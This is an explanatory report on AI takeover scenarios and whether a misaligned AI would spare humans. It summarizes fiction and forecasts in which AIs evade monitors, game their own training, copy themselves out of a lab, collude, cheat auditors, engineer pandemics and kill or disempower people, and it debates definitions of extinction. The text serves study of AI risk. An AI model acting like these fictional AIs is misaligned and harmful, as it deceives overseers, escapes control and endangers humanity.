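# Extinction or permanent disempowerment: how AI takeover stories end, and whether a misaligned AI would spare humans

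## What AI takeover stories are and the three ways they end

An AI takeover story is a narrative, usually set a few years ahead, that describes step by step how artificial intelligence could take control of the world against the wishes of the people who built it. Most of the writers work on AI safety or forecasting, and they publish on forums and websites and occasionally in books. *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, an index page on LessWrong, a forum where many of them post, lists nearly fifty pieces, some of which are commentary on other people's stories. In some stories everyone dies, in others humans survive without power, and in a few they live in comfort while nothing depends on them.

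Writers mostly offer these stories as possibilities, not forecasts. The *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), an effort by the small research group AI Impacts to produce such stories, aimed mainly to check whether abstract views about the future of AI, especially extinction scenarios, have a plausible concrete version. A participant drafts a story, others criticise its realism, and the participant revises it until the criticism dies down. This process can expose views that nobody can turn into a believable sequence of events, but it doesn't estimate how likely the surviving stories are.

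Added detail makes any particular story less likely. Suppose a plot depends on ten choices, each with an 80% chance of going the way the writer has it. If the choices are independent, the whole plot has about an 11% chance of happening. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the same point about their story of an AI named Sable, which takes up one of the three parts of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They do consider the ending predictable, because they think many paths lead to it. A story can illustrate that claim, but the claim still needs its own argument. Mechanize, in a hostile reply titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complains that the book offers parables and fiction in place of evidence, which is a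 fair criticism of anyone who treats the Sable story as proof.

*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, is closer to a forecast. Its writers call it their "best guess" and say their goal was predictive accuracy, but they acknowledge that it depicts one of many possible futures. They wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The group has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

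In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that people judge which futures are realistic partly by the films and novels they know, which he called "good-story bias". Hardly any film shows humanity dying suddenly, with no warning and no fight, because few people would enjoy watching it. This bias is a reason to distrust the feeling that an abrupt, undramatic ending is far-fetched, but it isn't evidence that such an ending is likely.

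### Misalignment, takeover and the resources at stake

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ seriously from what its developers intended. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two ways this could happen. Developers may specify the wrong objective, which the system then pursues even if it recognises that they meant something else. Or training may produce aims they did not intend, because developers reward a system for what it does and largely cannot see why it does it. Many different aims would produce the same good behaviour during training but different behaviour in situations that training never covered.

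In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs come to hold effectively all power over what happens on Earth and beyond. This need not look like a coup. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, told a story in two parts, a slow-rolling catastrophe and a sudden breakdown. He rejected the stereotype of a malicious machine that surprises its creators and quickly wins.

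In many stories the AI that takes over is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than all of humanity at nearly every task. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The usual argument for worry does not require an AI that capable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) starts with systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion.

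Such a system could win more than the Earth. The reachable resources, also called the cosmic endowment, are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) calculates that Earth will hold 10¹⁸ years of human life if it stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. His lower bound for biological humans spread through the accessible universe is 10³⁴ years. On those numbers, Earth makes up about one part in ten thousand trillion of the total. Collecting the rest would be slow because nothing travels faster than light, and Bostrom reckons a civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of it.

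### Why an AI with almost any large aim would want power

An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible could prove more with more computers, which need energy, metal and land. It couldn't prove any more if its operators switched it off. It would therefore have reason to gather resources and to stop its operators from switching it off, although nobody gave it either aim. Philosophers call such aims instrumental because the AI adopts them as means to something else.

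Let *f*(*R*) be how much the AI can achieve with resources *R*, and let *p* be the probability that it keeps running with its aims unchanged. It can then expect to achieve roughly *p* × *f*(*R*). For any aim that more resources would serve, *f* rises with *R*, so the AI gains by raising either *p* or *R*.

The argument applies only to open-ended aims that leave out human control. An AI whose only aim was to fetch one cup of coffee would have no use for vast resources, and no reason to care about its own survival once the coffee had arrived. An AI whose main aim was to stay under human correction would count seizing power as a failure. How often training will produce open-ended aims that leave out human control is much less certain than the argument itself. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded that the evidence doesn't justify great confidence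 either that AIs seeking power for misaligned ends are a grave threat to humanity's future or that they are no threat at all.

An AI would have to take humans into account partly because they might interfere with it, either by shutting it down or by building a second AI with different aims that would compete for the same matter and energy. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could give each side an incentive to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. Humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI expects them to act on that fear. Rendall and colleagues also argue that states competing for influence will want AIs that accumulate power on their behalf, and that the ones that do not put power first are likely to lose ground to those that do.

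An AI would not need to hate humans, or even be conscious, to kill or disempower them. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants living on the site of a planned hydroelectric project. The engineers have nothing against ants, but they flood the anthill. In Bostrom's example from 2002, someone gives a superintelligence a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

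### The three endings

In an **extinction** ending, the takeover leaves no human alive. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* closes with the line "Earth-born civilization has a glorious future ahead of it — but not with us" (quoted in the Des Moines magazine Cityview, 2026).

In **permanent disempowerment**, humans survive but can never again decide the course of the future. Christiano described a version on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) in which people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees. Almost everyone doing anything is then an AI that likes things as they are, so "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes".

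**Comfortable irrelevance** is the form of permanent disempowerment in which people have what they need but no outcome depends on what they do. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a similar scenario, "protector god", in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). As Conn (2017) summarizes it in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, an all-powerful AI makes people happy while intervening "only in ways that preserve our feeling of control", and hides so well that many humans doubt it exists.

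### Early lists that included survivors

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk already covered endings with survivors. He defined it as a risk where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and people could survive a disaster of the second kind. He compared this to the risks individuals face, where both death and a lifetime prison sentence are terminal outcomes.

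Bostrom sorted the risks into four classes. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, human life continues but never develops into the far more capable "posthuman" condition he hoped for. In a *shriek*, humanity reaches a posthuman condition but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value.

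Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence twice, as a "bang" if its goals lead it to annihilate humankind and as a "shriek" if it takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. He doesn't mention anyone dying in the second case, so his survey, one of the earliest on the subject, allows for a takeover with survivors.

By 2013 he had replaced the four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination, and he remarked that most discussion had dealt only with extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the highest economic productivity and greatest control over nature that are feasible. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but irreparably wastes most of the value it could have achieved. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with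 good prospects but later loses them permanently.

Bostrom's classes don't sort takeover stories neatly. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include an AI as well as its makers. One of his examples of flawed realization is a future in which machines replace biological intelligence and have no conscious experience. Every human might be dead in that future, but it would not fall into the class called human extinction. A future in which an AI takes the resources of space and supports the surviving humans, whether generously or meagerly, could also be a flawed realization, so all three endings fit into that one class. Bostrom was asking how much of the future's potential value a disaster destroys, and a disaster can destroy nearly all of it whether or not any humans survive.

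Tegmark's list deals more directly with what happens to people. In three of its twelve outcomes, superintelligence never arrives, because a surveillance state bans the research, society returns to pre-technological life, or humanity destroys itself first. Several of the others put an AI in charge. The "conquerors" are AIs that decide humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and get rid of them by a method the victims don't understand. The "descendants" are AIs that also replace humanity but allow it a graceful exit, so that people regard them much as proud parents regard a gifted child. Under the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society, and most people approve.

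In Tegmark's "zookeeper" outcome, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who "feel treated like zoo animals and lament ...". This is the plainest early picture of humans surviving without power, though a great many could also have died, since the AI keeps only "some". Tegmark's outcomes are not sorted by whether the AI is misaligned. A benevolent dictator, for example, might be an AI that escaped its developers' intentions or exactly the AI they set out to build.

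### What the disagreement is about

People who expect AI to seize control if developers stay on their current course disagree about what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in the title of their book that everyone dies. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents it as an "easy call" that, by default, whoever builds superhuman AI will lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. Christiano also takes loss of control seriously, but when he described it on AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, contrasted his account with the view that one day all humans will "wake up dead".

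The pessimists who disagree over how a takeover ends seem to differ about how a misaligned AI would behave, not about how bad extinction would be. Disagreements about AI risk usually aren't about how bad extinction would be either. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the guests diverged mainly over forecasts and over cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but they disagreed over questions such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only one podcast, and it compares optimists with pessimists rather than pessimists with each other.

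This report is about what an AI would do with some eight billion people who can no longer stop it, when keeping them alive would take a tiny share of the resources it could reach. An indifferent AI, which gives human survival no weight for or against, would not use even that share for their sake. An AI with slight care, willing to devote perhaps a billionth of its resources to what existing humans want, might easily keep them alive. Whether anyone survives a takeover depends in large part on which of these AIs developers are likely to produce, and on what each would do when sparing people takes so little.

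## Endings in which everyone dies, and what counts as extinction

Two takeover stories from 2025 end with nobody left alive: the story of Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote with four colleagues. In both, the AI finishes humanity off only once people can no longer stop it. That timing matters for the dispute over whether a misaligned AI would spare anyone, because even an AI that mildly prefers people alive might kill them if doing so helps it win, but one that has already won must have some other reason.

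### The Sable story

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarizes a story in which a fictional company, Galvanic, trains a reasoning model named Sable and runs it overnight on mathematics problems, using 200,000 processors. Sable uses part of the run to improve how it thinks, and its reasoning becomes so unfamiliar that Galvanic's monitors don't notice when it starts to consider escape. It also deliberately solves the problems in a way that will make the next round of training strengthen certain thoughts in its later copies. Galvanic then sells the model to large companies. The copies start to coordinate, steal the file that contains the model, and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 processors of their own.

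For some months nobody dies. Sable earns and steals money, befriends lonely people, acquires robots and looks for ways into biology laboratories. It worries most that somebody will build a competing AI, so it sabotages other developers, but it can't reach some military laboratories that keep their computers off the internet. Sable can't simply get ahead of them by training a smarter version of itself, because training would change what that version wants, which is the same alignment problem Galvanic had with Sable.

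Sable's solution is to engineer a disease that causes cancers and to control the cure. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population has died, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. Sable-mini, the public version of the model, can work out a personal cure for each patient, so humanity devotes every AI processor in the world to running it. A year later the cancers come back, and factories build humanoid robots to replace the dead. The pandemic has several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes on a video version that simplified the plot.

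These deaths are part of the takeover, and they stop well short of extinction because Sable still needs people to keep the power stations and data centres running. Sable wanted the disease so that it could choose whom to save. The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, has Sable kill off humanity with an engineered cancer, which merges two separate events. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is closer to the plot because it describes an AI bringing humanity "to its knees".

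The rest of humanity dies later. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable fully understands its own workings. It can now improve itself without changing its aims, and it rapidly becomes a superintelligence. Within about a week it has molecular factories far better than any human technology and no longer needs human workers. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people on purpose, but in their story people would die even if it didn't. Its power plants give off enough heat to boil the oceans. If anyone survived that, solar collectors would destroy the crops, or a swarm of panels around the sun would block the light. Sable turns Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and interstellar probes.

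However the last people die, Sable has no need to weaken anyone by then, so the extinction depends entirely on the assumption that it gives their survival no weight.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The race ending begins when a committee at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, a model that the company's safety researchers correctly suspect of working against them. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. According to the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Agent-5 might be able to seize power openly by then, but people could still shut it down, so it works through ordinary politics instead.

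Over the next two years the United States and China build up AI-run armies and industries. In 2029 the two countries' AIs propose a peace deal that would replace them both with a single new system, Consensus-1. The public believes it will serve everyone, but it embodies a bargain between two misaligned AIs, and it has no rival.

For some months in *AI 2027*, people no longer matter much, but the AIs have not turned on anyone and most people are doing very well. They have cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a luxurious basic income, although they know that the AIs would win any fight. Then the robot economy runs out of room. An AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months of 2030 building around people, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In the middle of the year it "finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment" and kills almost everyone with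 biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival" in a memory bank that also holds human genomes. By 2035 AI-run industry has spread through the solar system, and datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. Engineered creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", read reports in office-like rooms on what is going on and excitedly approve of everything.

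### Killing after the takeover is secure

Killing everyone gives Consensus-1 more land and means it no longer has to build around people, but it gains hardly any power. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, made this point in a discussion of how many people a takeover would kill. He was replying to a reader who had argued that wiping out humanity would benefit almost any misaligned AI that still had reason to worry about people. Greenblatt said the killing at the end of *AI 2027* made almost no difference to the AI's prospects of taking over. Killing large numbers of people earlier would have made events less predictable and might have provoked a stronger response, while the AI could keep accumulating power without doing so. The plot supports his view, since *AI 2027* explains that Consensus-1 waits "unusually long" before its betrayal because it wants to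 be sure of success.

Another reader objected that an AI, unlike the leaders of a human coup, doesn't need a population to rule, and that killing nearly everyone would rid it of an intelligent adversary. The contrast with human coups is fair, but an AI that would lose little by killing people might not gain much by it either. Greenblatt asked whether killing 90% of people instead of 30% would improve an AI's odds. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he accepts that it might if the AI had won a good deal of power but not total dominance. Sable is in roughly that position during its pandemic, yet it wants most people alive for the time being.

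Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the killing would succeed. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he calls it "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes, because the attacker gets extraordinary new technology while the defenders have only what exists today. If he is right, Consensus-1 takes a real risk to gain some land. His objection would be strongest if some powerful AI still worked for people. By 2030 in the race ending, none does, and people depend on the attacker for nearly everything, including their defence.

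The extinction in *AI 2027* rests on an assumption about what the AI wants. The scenario gives Agent-4 a mixture of drives: to keep doing AI research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid being shut down. Agent-4 is described as having almost no concern for what humans want, much as most people have almost no concern for what insects want. If that is right, a little extra land is reason enough to kill everyone. If the AI cared slightly more, the same takeover could leave people alive, since robots that can find every survivor in a bunker or a submarine could also have moved people out of the way.

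The AI in this ending still has some interest in humans. It keeps the scans and makes creatures whose approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. It seems to want something rather like people, though it puts no value on the people who already exist.

### Definitions of death and extinction

Once robots start scanning brains, it becomes harder to say who has died. The obvious definition of extinction is biological: humanity is extinct when the last member of *Homo sapiens* is dead. This definition is easy to apply but gives strange results. Humanity would count as extinct if everyone gladly became an upload, a human mind copied from a brain scan and run on a computer, but not if an AI rewired everyone's brains so that they wanted only to serve it.

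Greenblatt's definitions, in the Redwood Research essay, are about persons more than bodies. He counts the following as death, besides the ordinary kind:

- An AI changes someone without their informed consent, and the person would consider the change about as bad as dying, or worse.
- An AI changes someone without their informed consent so much that they become, in effect, an extremely different person, for example one with wildly different preferences.
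- An AI uploads someone without their consent, and the person would not be fine with this on reflection. What happens to them after the upload may be the reason.

Uploading someone does not count as death if they agree to it or would be fine with it on reflection. By this definition, extinction means that every human in this universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover, and because of it.

The 300-year window is long enough to include slow methods. If an AI killed nobody but prevented all births, the last people would die after about 120 years. The cutoff is arbitrary, and it would exclude a case in which an AI looked after humans for four centuries and then killed them. But some limit is necessary, because an AI that controlled everything for billions of years would probably help cause whatever finally happened to humanity.

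Greenblatt also excludes cases where humans make an informed decision to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. Tegmark's "descendants" scenario, in which people come to regard their AI successors as gifted children, might be such a case. That depends on whether a superintelligence could inform people about the decision without making it for them.

The biological definition and Greenblatt's disagree in both directions:

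| Outcome | Biological definition | Greenblatt's definitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI stores everyone's brain scan and never runs any of them | Extinction | Extinction |
| Everyone agrees to become an upload | Extinction | Survival |
| An AI uploads everyone without asking, and they would be fine with it on reflection | Extinction | Survival |
| An AI uploads everyone without asking, and they would not be fine with it | Extinction | Extinction |
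| An AI drastically alters everyone's wishes without consent | Survival | Extinction |
| Everyone dies, and an AI makes humanlike creatures | Extinction | Extinction |
| Everyone dies, and an AI later restarts humanity from records | Extinction, then a new start | Probably extinction |

From here on, extinction has Greenblatt's meaning with one addition. A takeover ends in extinction if it leaves alive nobody who was alive before it and nobody descended from those people through an unbroken line of living humans. A stored scan is not alive unless it is running. The addition is the unbroken line, which covers replacements and fresh starts, cases that Greenblatt's wording doesn't fully settle.

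### Stored scans and uploads without consent

By this definition *AI 2027* ends in extinction, because nothing is running the scans in the memory bank. A reader of Greenblatt's essay argued that an upload that stays paused is as good as dead, and Greenblatt agreed, provided nobody ever restarts it. He added that running some uploads would take so few resources that he would expect an AI with any motive to run them to do so. *AI 2027* mentions revival as a possible use for the scans. If Consensus-1 revived everyone fifty years later and they were content with their new lives, humanity would count as having survived, even though the killings in 2030 were the same. This result is uncomfortable, but people already speak in a similar way about a patient whose heart stops and whom doctors revive.

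The much older question of whether a revived copy would be the same person came up in the discussion of Vladimir Nesov's essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He and a reader were talking about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology can restore them. Nesov thinks a person is not yet lost if enough of their brain's structure survives, even just in a scan, for a superintelligence to infer the mind it held. The reader cared about whether their own first-person experience would continue, and compared a restored copy to a twin who had branched off unusually late.

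Under Greenblatt's definitions, whether an uploaded person has died depends on which of these views that person holds. If an AI uploaded people without asking them, those who think like Nesov might have survived and those who think like his reader would have died, even though the AI did the same thing to both groups. Extinction requires every human to be dead, so a single upload who was content with the result would prevent it. An outcome can therefore count as "not extinct" even if nearly everyone alive today would regard it as their own death.

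In a reply to Greenblatt, Soares raised more difficulties about AIs that might keep copies of humans to sell to aliens. An AI could sell several copies of the same person, a copy that doesn't start running until billions of years later, or one that the buyers distort before they restore it. He thinks the ordinary concept of death becomes unreliable in such cases. He also expects that most ways of carrying out the plan would include a step that most people would call death, so he doesn't think the possibility calls for a caveat when he explains the basic danger, although he is happy to acknowledge it.

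Another reader pressed Greenblatt on uploads that people accept only afterwards, which the reader thought could reasonably be called either survival or death. An AI might act on its own judgment of what people would want after a month's thought. It might also set up the choice so that people could die, live at some modest standard, or become uploads and live a thousand times better. Most people would probably choose to become uploads, but the reader considered this "ambiguous consent at best" and suspected that most people, given their current beliefs, would say it was more like death than not.

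Greenblatt was inclined to say that people survive an upload if they would be fine with it on reflection, though he found the question messy. He doubted that the answer would matter in many outcomes, because he expected that keeping people physically alive would take an AI only slightly more resources than uploading them. He said his estimates would not change much even if every upload without informed consent counted as death. A third reader thought that many people, especially those who expect their souls to live on, would find all these alternatives more frightening than dying.

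An upload's later approval is weak evidence because the upload runs on the AI's own machines, and an AI that can copy a mind can probably adjust it too. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of the AI. An upload's approval should count only if the AI has left that person's judgement alone, and the fact that the uploads in a story are happy doesn't show that it has.

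### Altered people and humanlike creatures

Counting a drastic change of wishes as death is the most disputable part of Greenblatt's scheme. A religious conversion or a long addiction can leave someone with very different wishes, but people don't consider that person dead. He limits the idea to extreme changes without informed consent, but an AI could change people's wishes a great deal without meeting both conditions. In *AI 2027*, most people spend the last months before the killing on "hyper-entertainment" that they choose for themselves, and years of it might change them as much as brain surgery would.

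Greenblatt's broader definition of death, which includes the altered people, is worth accepting here because it suits the question of whether an AI would spare humans. If an AI keeps eight billion bodies alive but replaces what all of them want, it has not spared the people who had those bodies before. It would be simpler to say that the altered people are alive and that something terrible has happened to them, and Greenblatt leaves room for this by noting that people could suffer outcomes that aren't death but are as bad or worse. The broader definition also has a vague border, so a story in which people change slowly and half willingly is hard to classify.

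The office creatures of *AI 2027* are an easier case. The AI makes them, and everyone who was alive before the takeover is dead, so they replace humanity without continuing it. The comparison with corgis suggests a harder case, because people bred corgis from wolves over many generations, and every animal in the line was the offspring of living parents. Soares used the same history on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), to explain what he would expect from an AI that cared about humans a little. He said that humans cared about wolves a little, but cared more about something that wasn't quite a wolf.

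An AI could breed people selectively by deciding who had children, so that each generation was slightly more to its liking. Greenblatt's rule about changing a person would not apply, since no individual would be altered. The line of descent would also be unbroken, so this counts as survival for as long as the descendants are still human, although there would be no particular year in which they stopped being human.

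### Humanity restarted from records

Nesov described the most extreme case in reply to a reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, who had suggested that an impatient superintelligence might convert the biosphere into computers before saving anyone. Nesov answered that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could skip even uploading people, and restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives later, when people were no longer in the way. AIs would at first pose as a human society so that the new people had one to join. Nesov wrote that this "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity", and offered it as a rough sketch of something a superintelligence would do more elegantly.

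By the "future of humanity" Nesov means all the later developments and minds that originate in present human civilisation, which in the distant future might include few biological humans or none. The new people in his example would count as part of that future, because they would inherit human genes and culture. But no living person would connect them to the people who died, so on the definition above humanity went extinct and an AI later made more humans. Greenblatt's wording makes this slightly less certain. He sets aside humans whom an AI creates later if they "aren't really downstream of currently living humans", and somebody could argue that people grown from our stored genomes are downstream of us.

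Consensus-1 has everything it needs to restart humanity, since its memory bank contains human genomes as well as brain scans. If it did, Nesov could say that the future of humanity had survived the events of 2030. But *AI 2027* could still end as it does, with a glorious future that doesn't include us.

Other writers use "extinction" more broadly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the view that humanity will lose control of superintelligence the "extinction doctrine", and includes predictions in which civilisation collapses but people survive, or in which AIs permanently subjugate humanity. The paper defends the name because extinction is the outcome this school predicts most often, and because the other outcomes are comparable in scale and just as irrevocable. Its use of "extinction" can therefore cover an ending in which eight billion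 people live under an AI's rule. Nesov, by contrast, can describe an ending that kills all eight billion as one that preserves humanity's future, so two people who give the same probability of extinction may be forecasting quite different events.

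## Endings in which humans survive without power

The word "disempowerment" causes similar confusion, because some writers apply it to futures with no humans in them. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as his example. He reasons that people will be able to build AI capable of this, and that competition will push somebody to build it. He expects some of these systems to be misaligned, because alignment is hard and many groups may build them. The misaligned systems will then try to disempower humanity, because doing so helps with a wide range of aims.

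When Leong (2024) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected in a comment that Dung's term "disempowerment" covered two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but live well, and AIs generally treat them well. In the other, AIs keep people poor and oppressed forever. Barnett thought the first was acceptable and more or less what AI would bring by default, while the second was much worse and less likely. Dung agreed that he could have explained the term better, and said he had mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. He thought the ambiguity mattered only to the last step of his argument, since anyone who expects AIs to compromise with humans should find Barnett's mild future far more likely than the harsh one.

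Barnett expects compromise, because war destroys things that both sides want. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that two sides won't settle if they disagree enough about who would win. In his example, the AIs think they have a 99% chance of winning and the humans think they have a 50% chance. Each side then demands at least what it expects to get by fighting, so the demands add up to at least 149% of the total. With those odds, a war would have to destroy about a third of the total before both sides preferred a settlement. Barnett accepted that such a war was plausible but didn't consider it the default.

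The term "permanent disempowerment" here excludes extinction and covers both of Barnett's futures.

### What people would lose

In the philosophy paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. People suffer *domination* when an AI has illegitimate power over them, meaning roughly that it can make them do things without having to consider their interests. They suffer *incapacitation* when they can no longer find food and shelter, form relationships and build good lives. Humanity suffers *disenfranchisement* when AI systems, rather than humans, play the key role in deciding how civilisation develops.

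Permanent disempowerment is disenfranchisement that never ends. It almost automatically involves domination, at least on the view that an AI dominates people if it could overrule them all, even if it never does. Incapacitation is a separate matter, and it accounts for most of the difference between Barnett's two futures.

Disenfranchisement, as Bales defines it, happens to humanity as a whole rather than to individuals. Most people alive today have almost no say in where civilisation is heading, but humanity does, because humans make the decisions. By this definition, humanity would still have a say under a human dictator who decided everything on a whim.

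AIs could gain a great deal of power without humans losing any. The usual argument that AIs will seek power concerns what Bales calls power-to, the capacity to get things done, which money, computers and energy all increase. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains this kind of power, and so do the patients. Humans would therefore not necessarily become powerless just because AIs became powerful. Bales describes two ways it could happen. AIs might take resources that people need, or reshape the world in ways that make it harder to live in. They might also control people directly, to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both are more likely if the AIs have what he calls broadly-scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large distances and can always be better achieved with more resources.

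In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People might flourish on Earth but influence almost nothing that happens. He leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, because humans would still run a society of their own. It counts as disempowerment in this report because Earth is a tiny part of the reachable resources.

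Bales suggests two reasons why the AIs might leave Earth alone. They might have some minimal concern for human flourishing, or humans might have weapons so destructive, and so well protected against a first strike, that taking Earth wouldn't be worth the risk. The second case is hardly a takeover, because humans could still deter the AIs, and it would last only as long as the weapons remained a threat.

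Bales thinks the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AIs, and that the case for expecting such AIs is speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. But he concludes that the case for expecting disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about how capable and ambitious AIs will be.

### Why a settled AI order could last

Losing power usually isn't permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) reviews what ended past regimes and argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of those causes. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It calls a feature of the future locked in when there was real uncertainty about its long-run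 outcome and most of that uncertainty has disappeared. The paper argues that lock-in would be feasible but says much less about how likely it is.

Human institutions pass on their aims through writing and training, which lose some of the meaning. An AI could store its aims as data, or store a whole mind that knows how to apply them to new cases, and copy either one exactly. Suppose it keeps three copies of each digit, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted. A majority vote among the three would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, so protecting information for millions of years takes little extra storage. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the AI would also have to spread them over many places to keep a single event, such as a meteor strike, from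 destroying them all.

Human leaders also age and die, and their successors often have different goals. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, abolishing ageing would not be enough to make a regime last, and whether anyone could overthrow it matters more.

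An AI that dominated the world would have little reason to fear being overthrown. Coups succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, but this regime's soldiers and police would be AIs that shared its aims. It could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or leaving to settle elsewhere in space. The main outside threats Finnveden and colleagues see are an alien civilisation, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe.

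They are less confident that an AI could prevent its own aims from changing. An AI can be copied exactly, but if it keeps learning, it may come to want something new, especially if its values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be. An AI regime could guard against this by consulting an unaltered copy of its original self on every important decision, or by asking many copies with different experiences and taking the majority view. If that didn't work, it could forbid the kinds of thinking that might change its values, including philosophy.

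These safeguards assume that the ruling AI knows how to give other AIs its own aims, which Sable, in the Yudkowsky and Soares story, doesn't know for three years. Humans could remain powerless even if the safeguards failed. If the first AI's aims drifted, or a successor overthrew it, an AI would still control the factories and armies, and people would be no closer to getting them back. Human disempowerment is therefore easier to make permanent than any particular AI's aims.

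Human survival is much harder to make permanent, because it depends on every later ruler continuing to tolerate people. If the AIs in charge had a 0.1% chance each century of ceasing to care whether humans live, people would have about a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting a million. The 0.1% is invented, but any constant risk would eventually make survival very unlikely. Humans can survive indefinitely under AI rule only if the AIs' regard for them is locked in as well. If the AIs killed everyone after Greenblatt's 300-year limit, the ending would still count as disempowerment.

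Wei Dai raised a related worry in his exchange with Barnett. Humans who made peace with AIs couldn't be sure that the AIs wouldn't dispossess them later, once they were even stronger. He thought this was the most likely result, whether it happened all at once or gradually through scams, persuasion, blackmail and theft. Humans would by then consume far more than they produced, and he pointed out that societies have often killed or dispossessed classes of people like that, such as landlords after communist takeovers.

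### A story that leaves the ending open

People could lose power without any AI setting out to take it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises an argument by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues that even incremental progress in AI could cause this. They argue that as machines outcompete humans at nearly everything a society needs, from labour and decision-making to art, society would need humans less and human influence would shrink.

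In 2021 Christiano wrote a story that ends in an AI takeover. At the start, AI systems run factories, invest people's savings, and design weapons and further AI systems. Humans can't follow the reasoning, so they judge the systems by whether savings grow, products sell and cities stay safe in war games. Sometimes an AI cheats, for example by colluding with the auditors who value a factory's output. People respond with more cameras, audits and heavier penalties, and the AIs learn to make sure nothing looks wrong even a year later.

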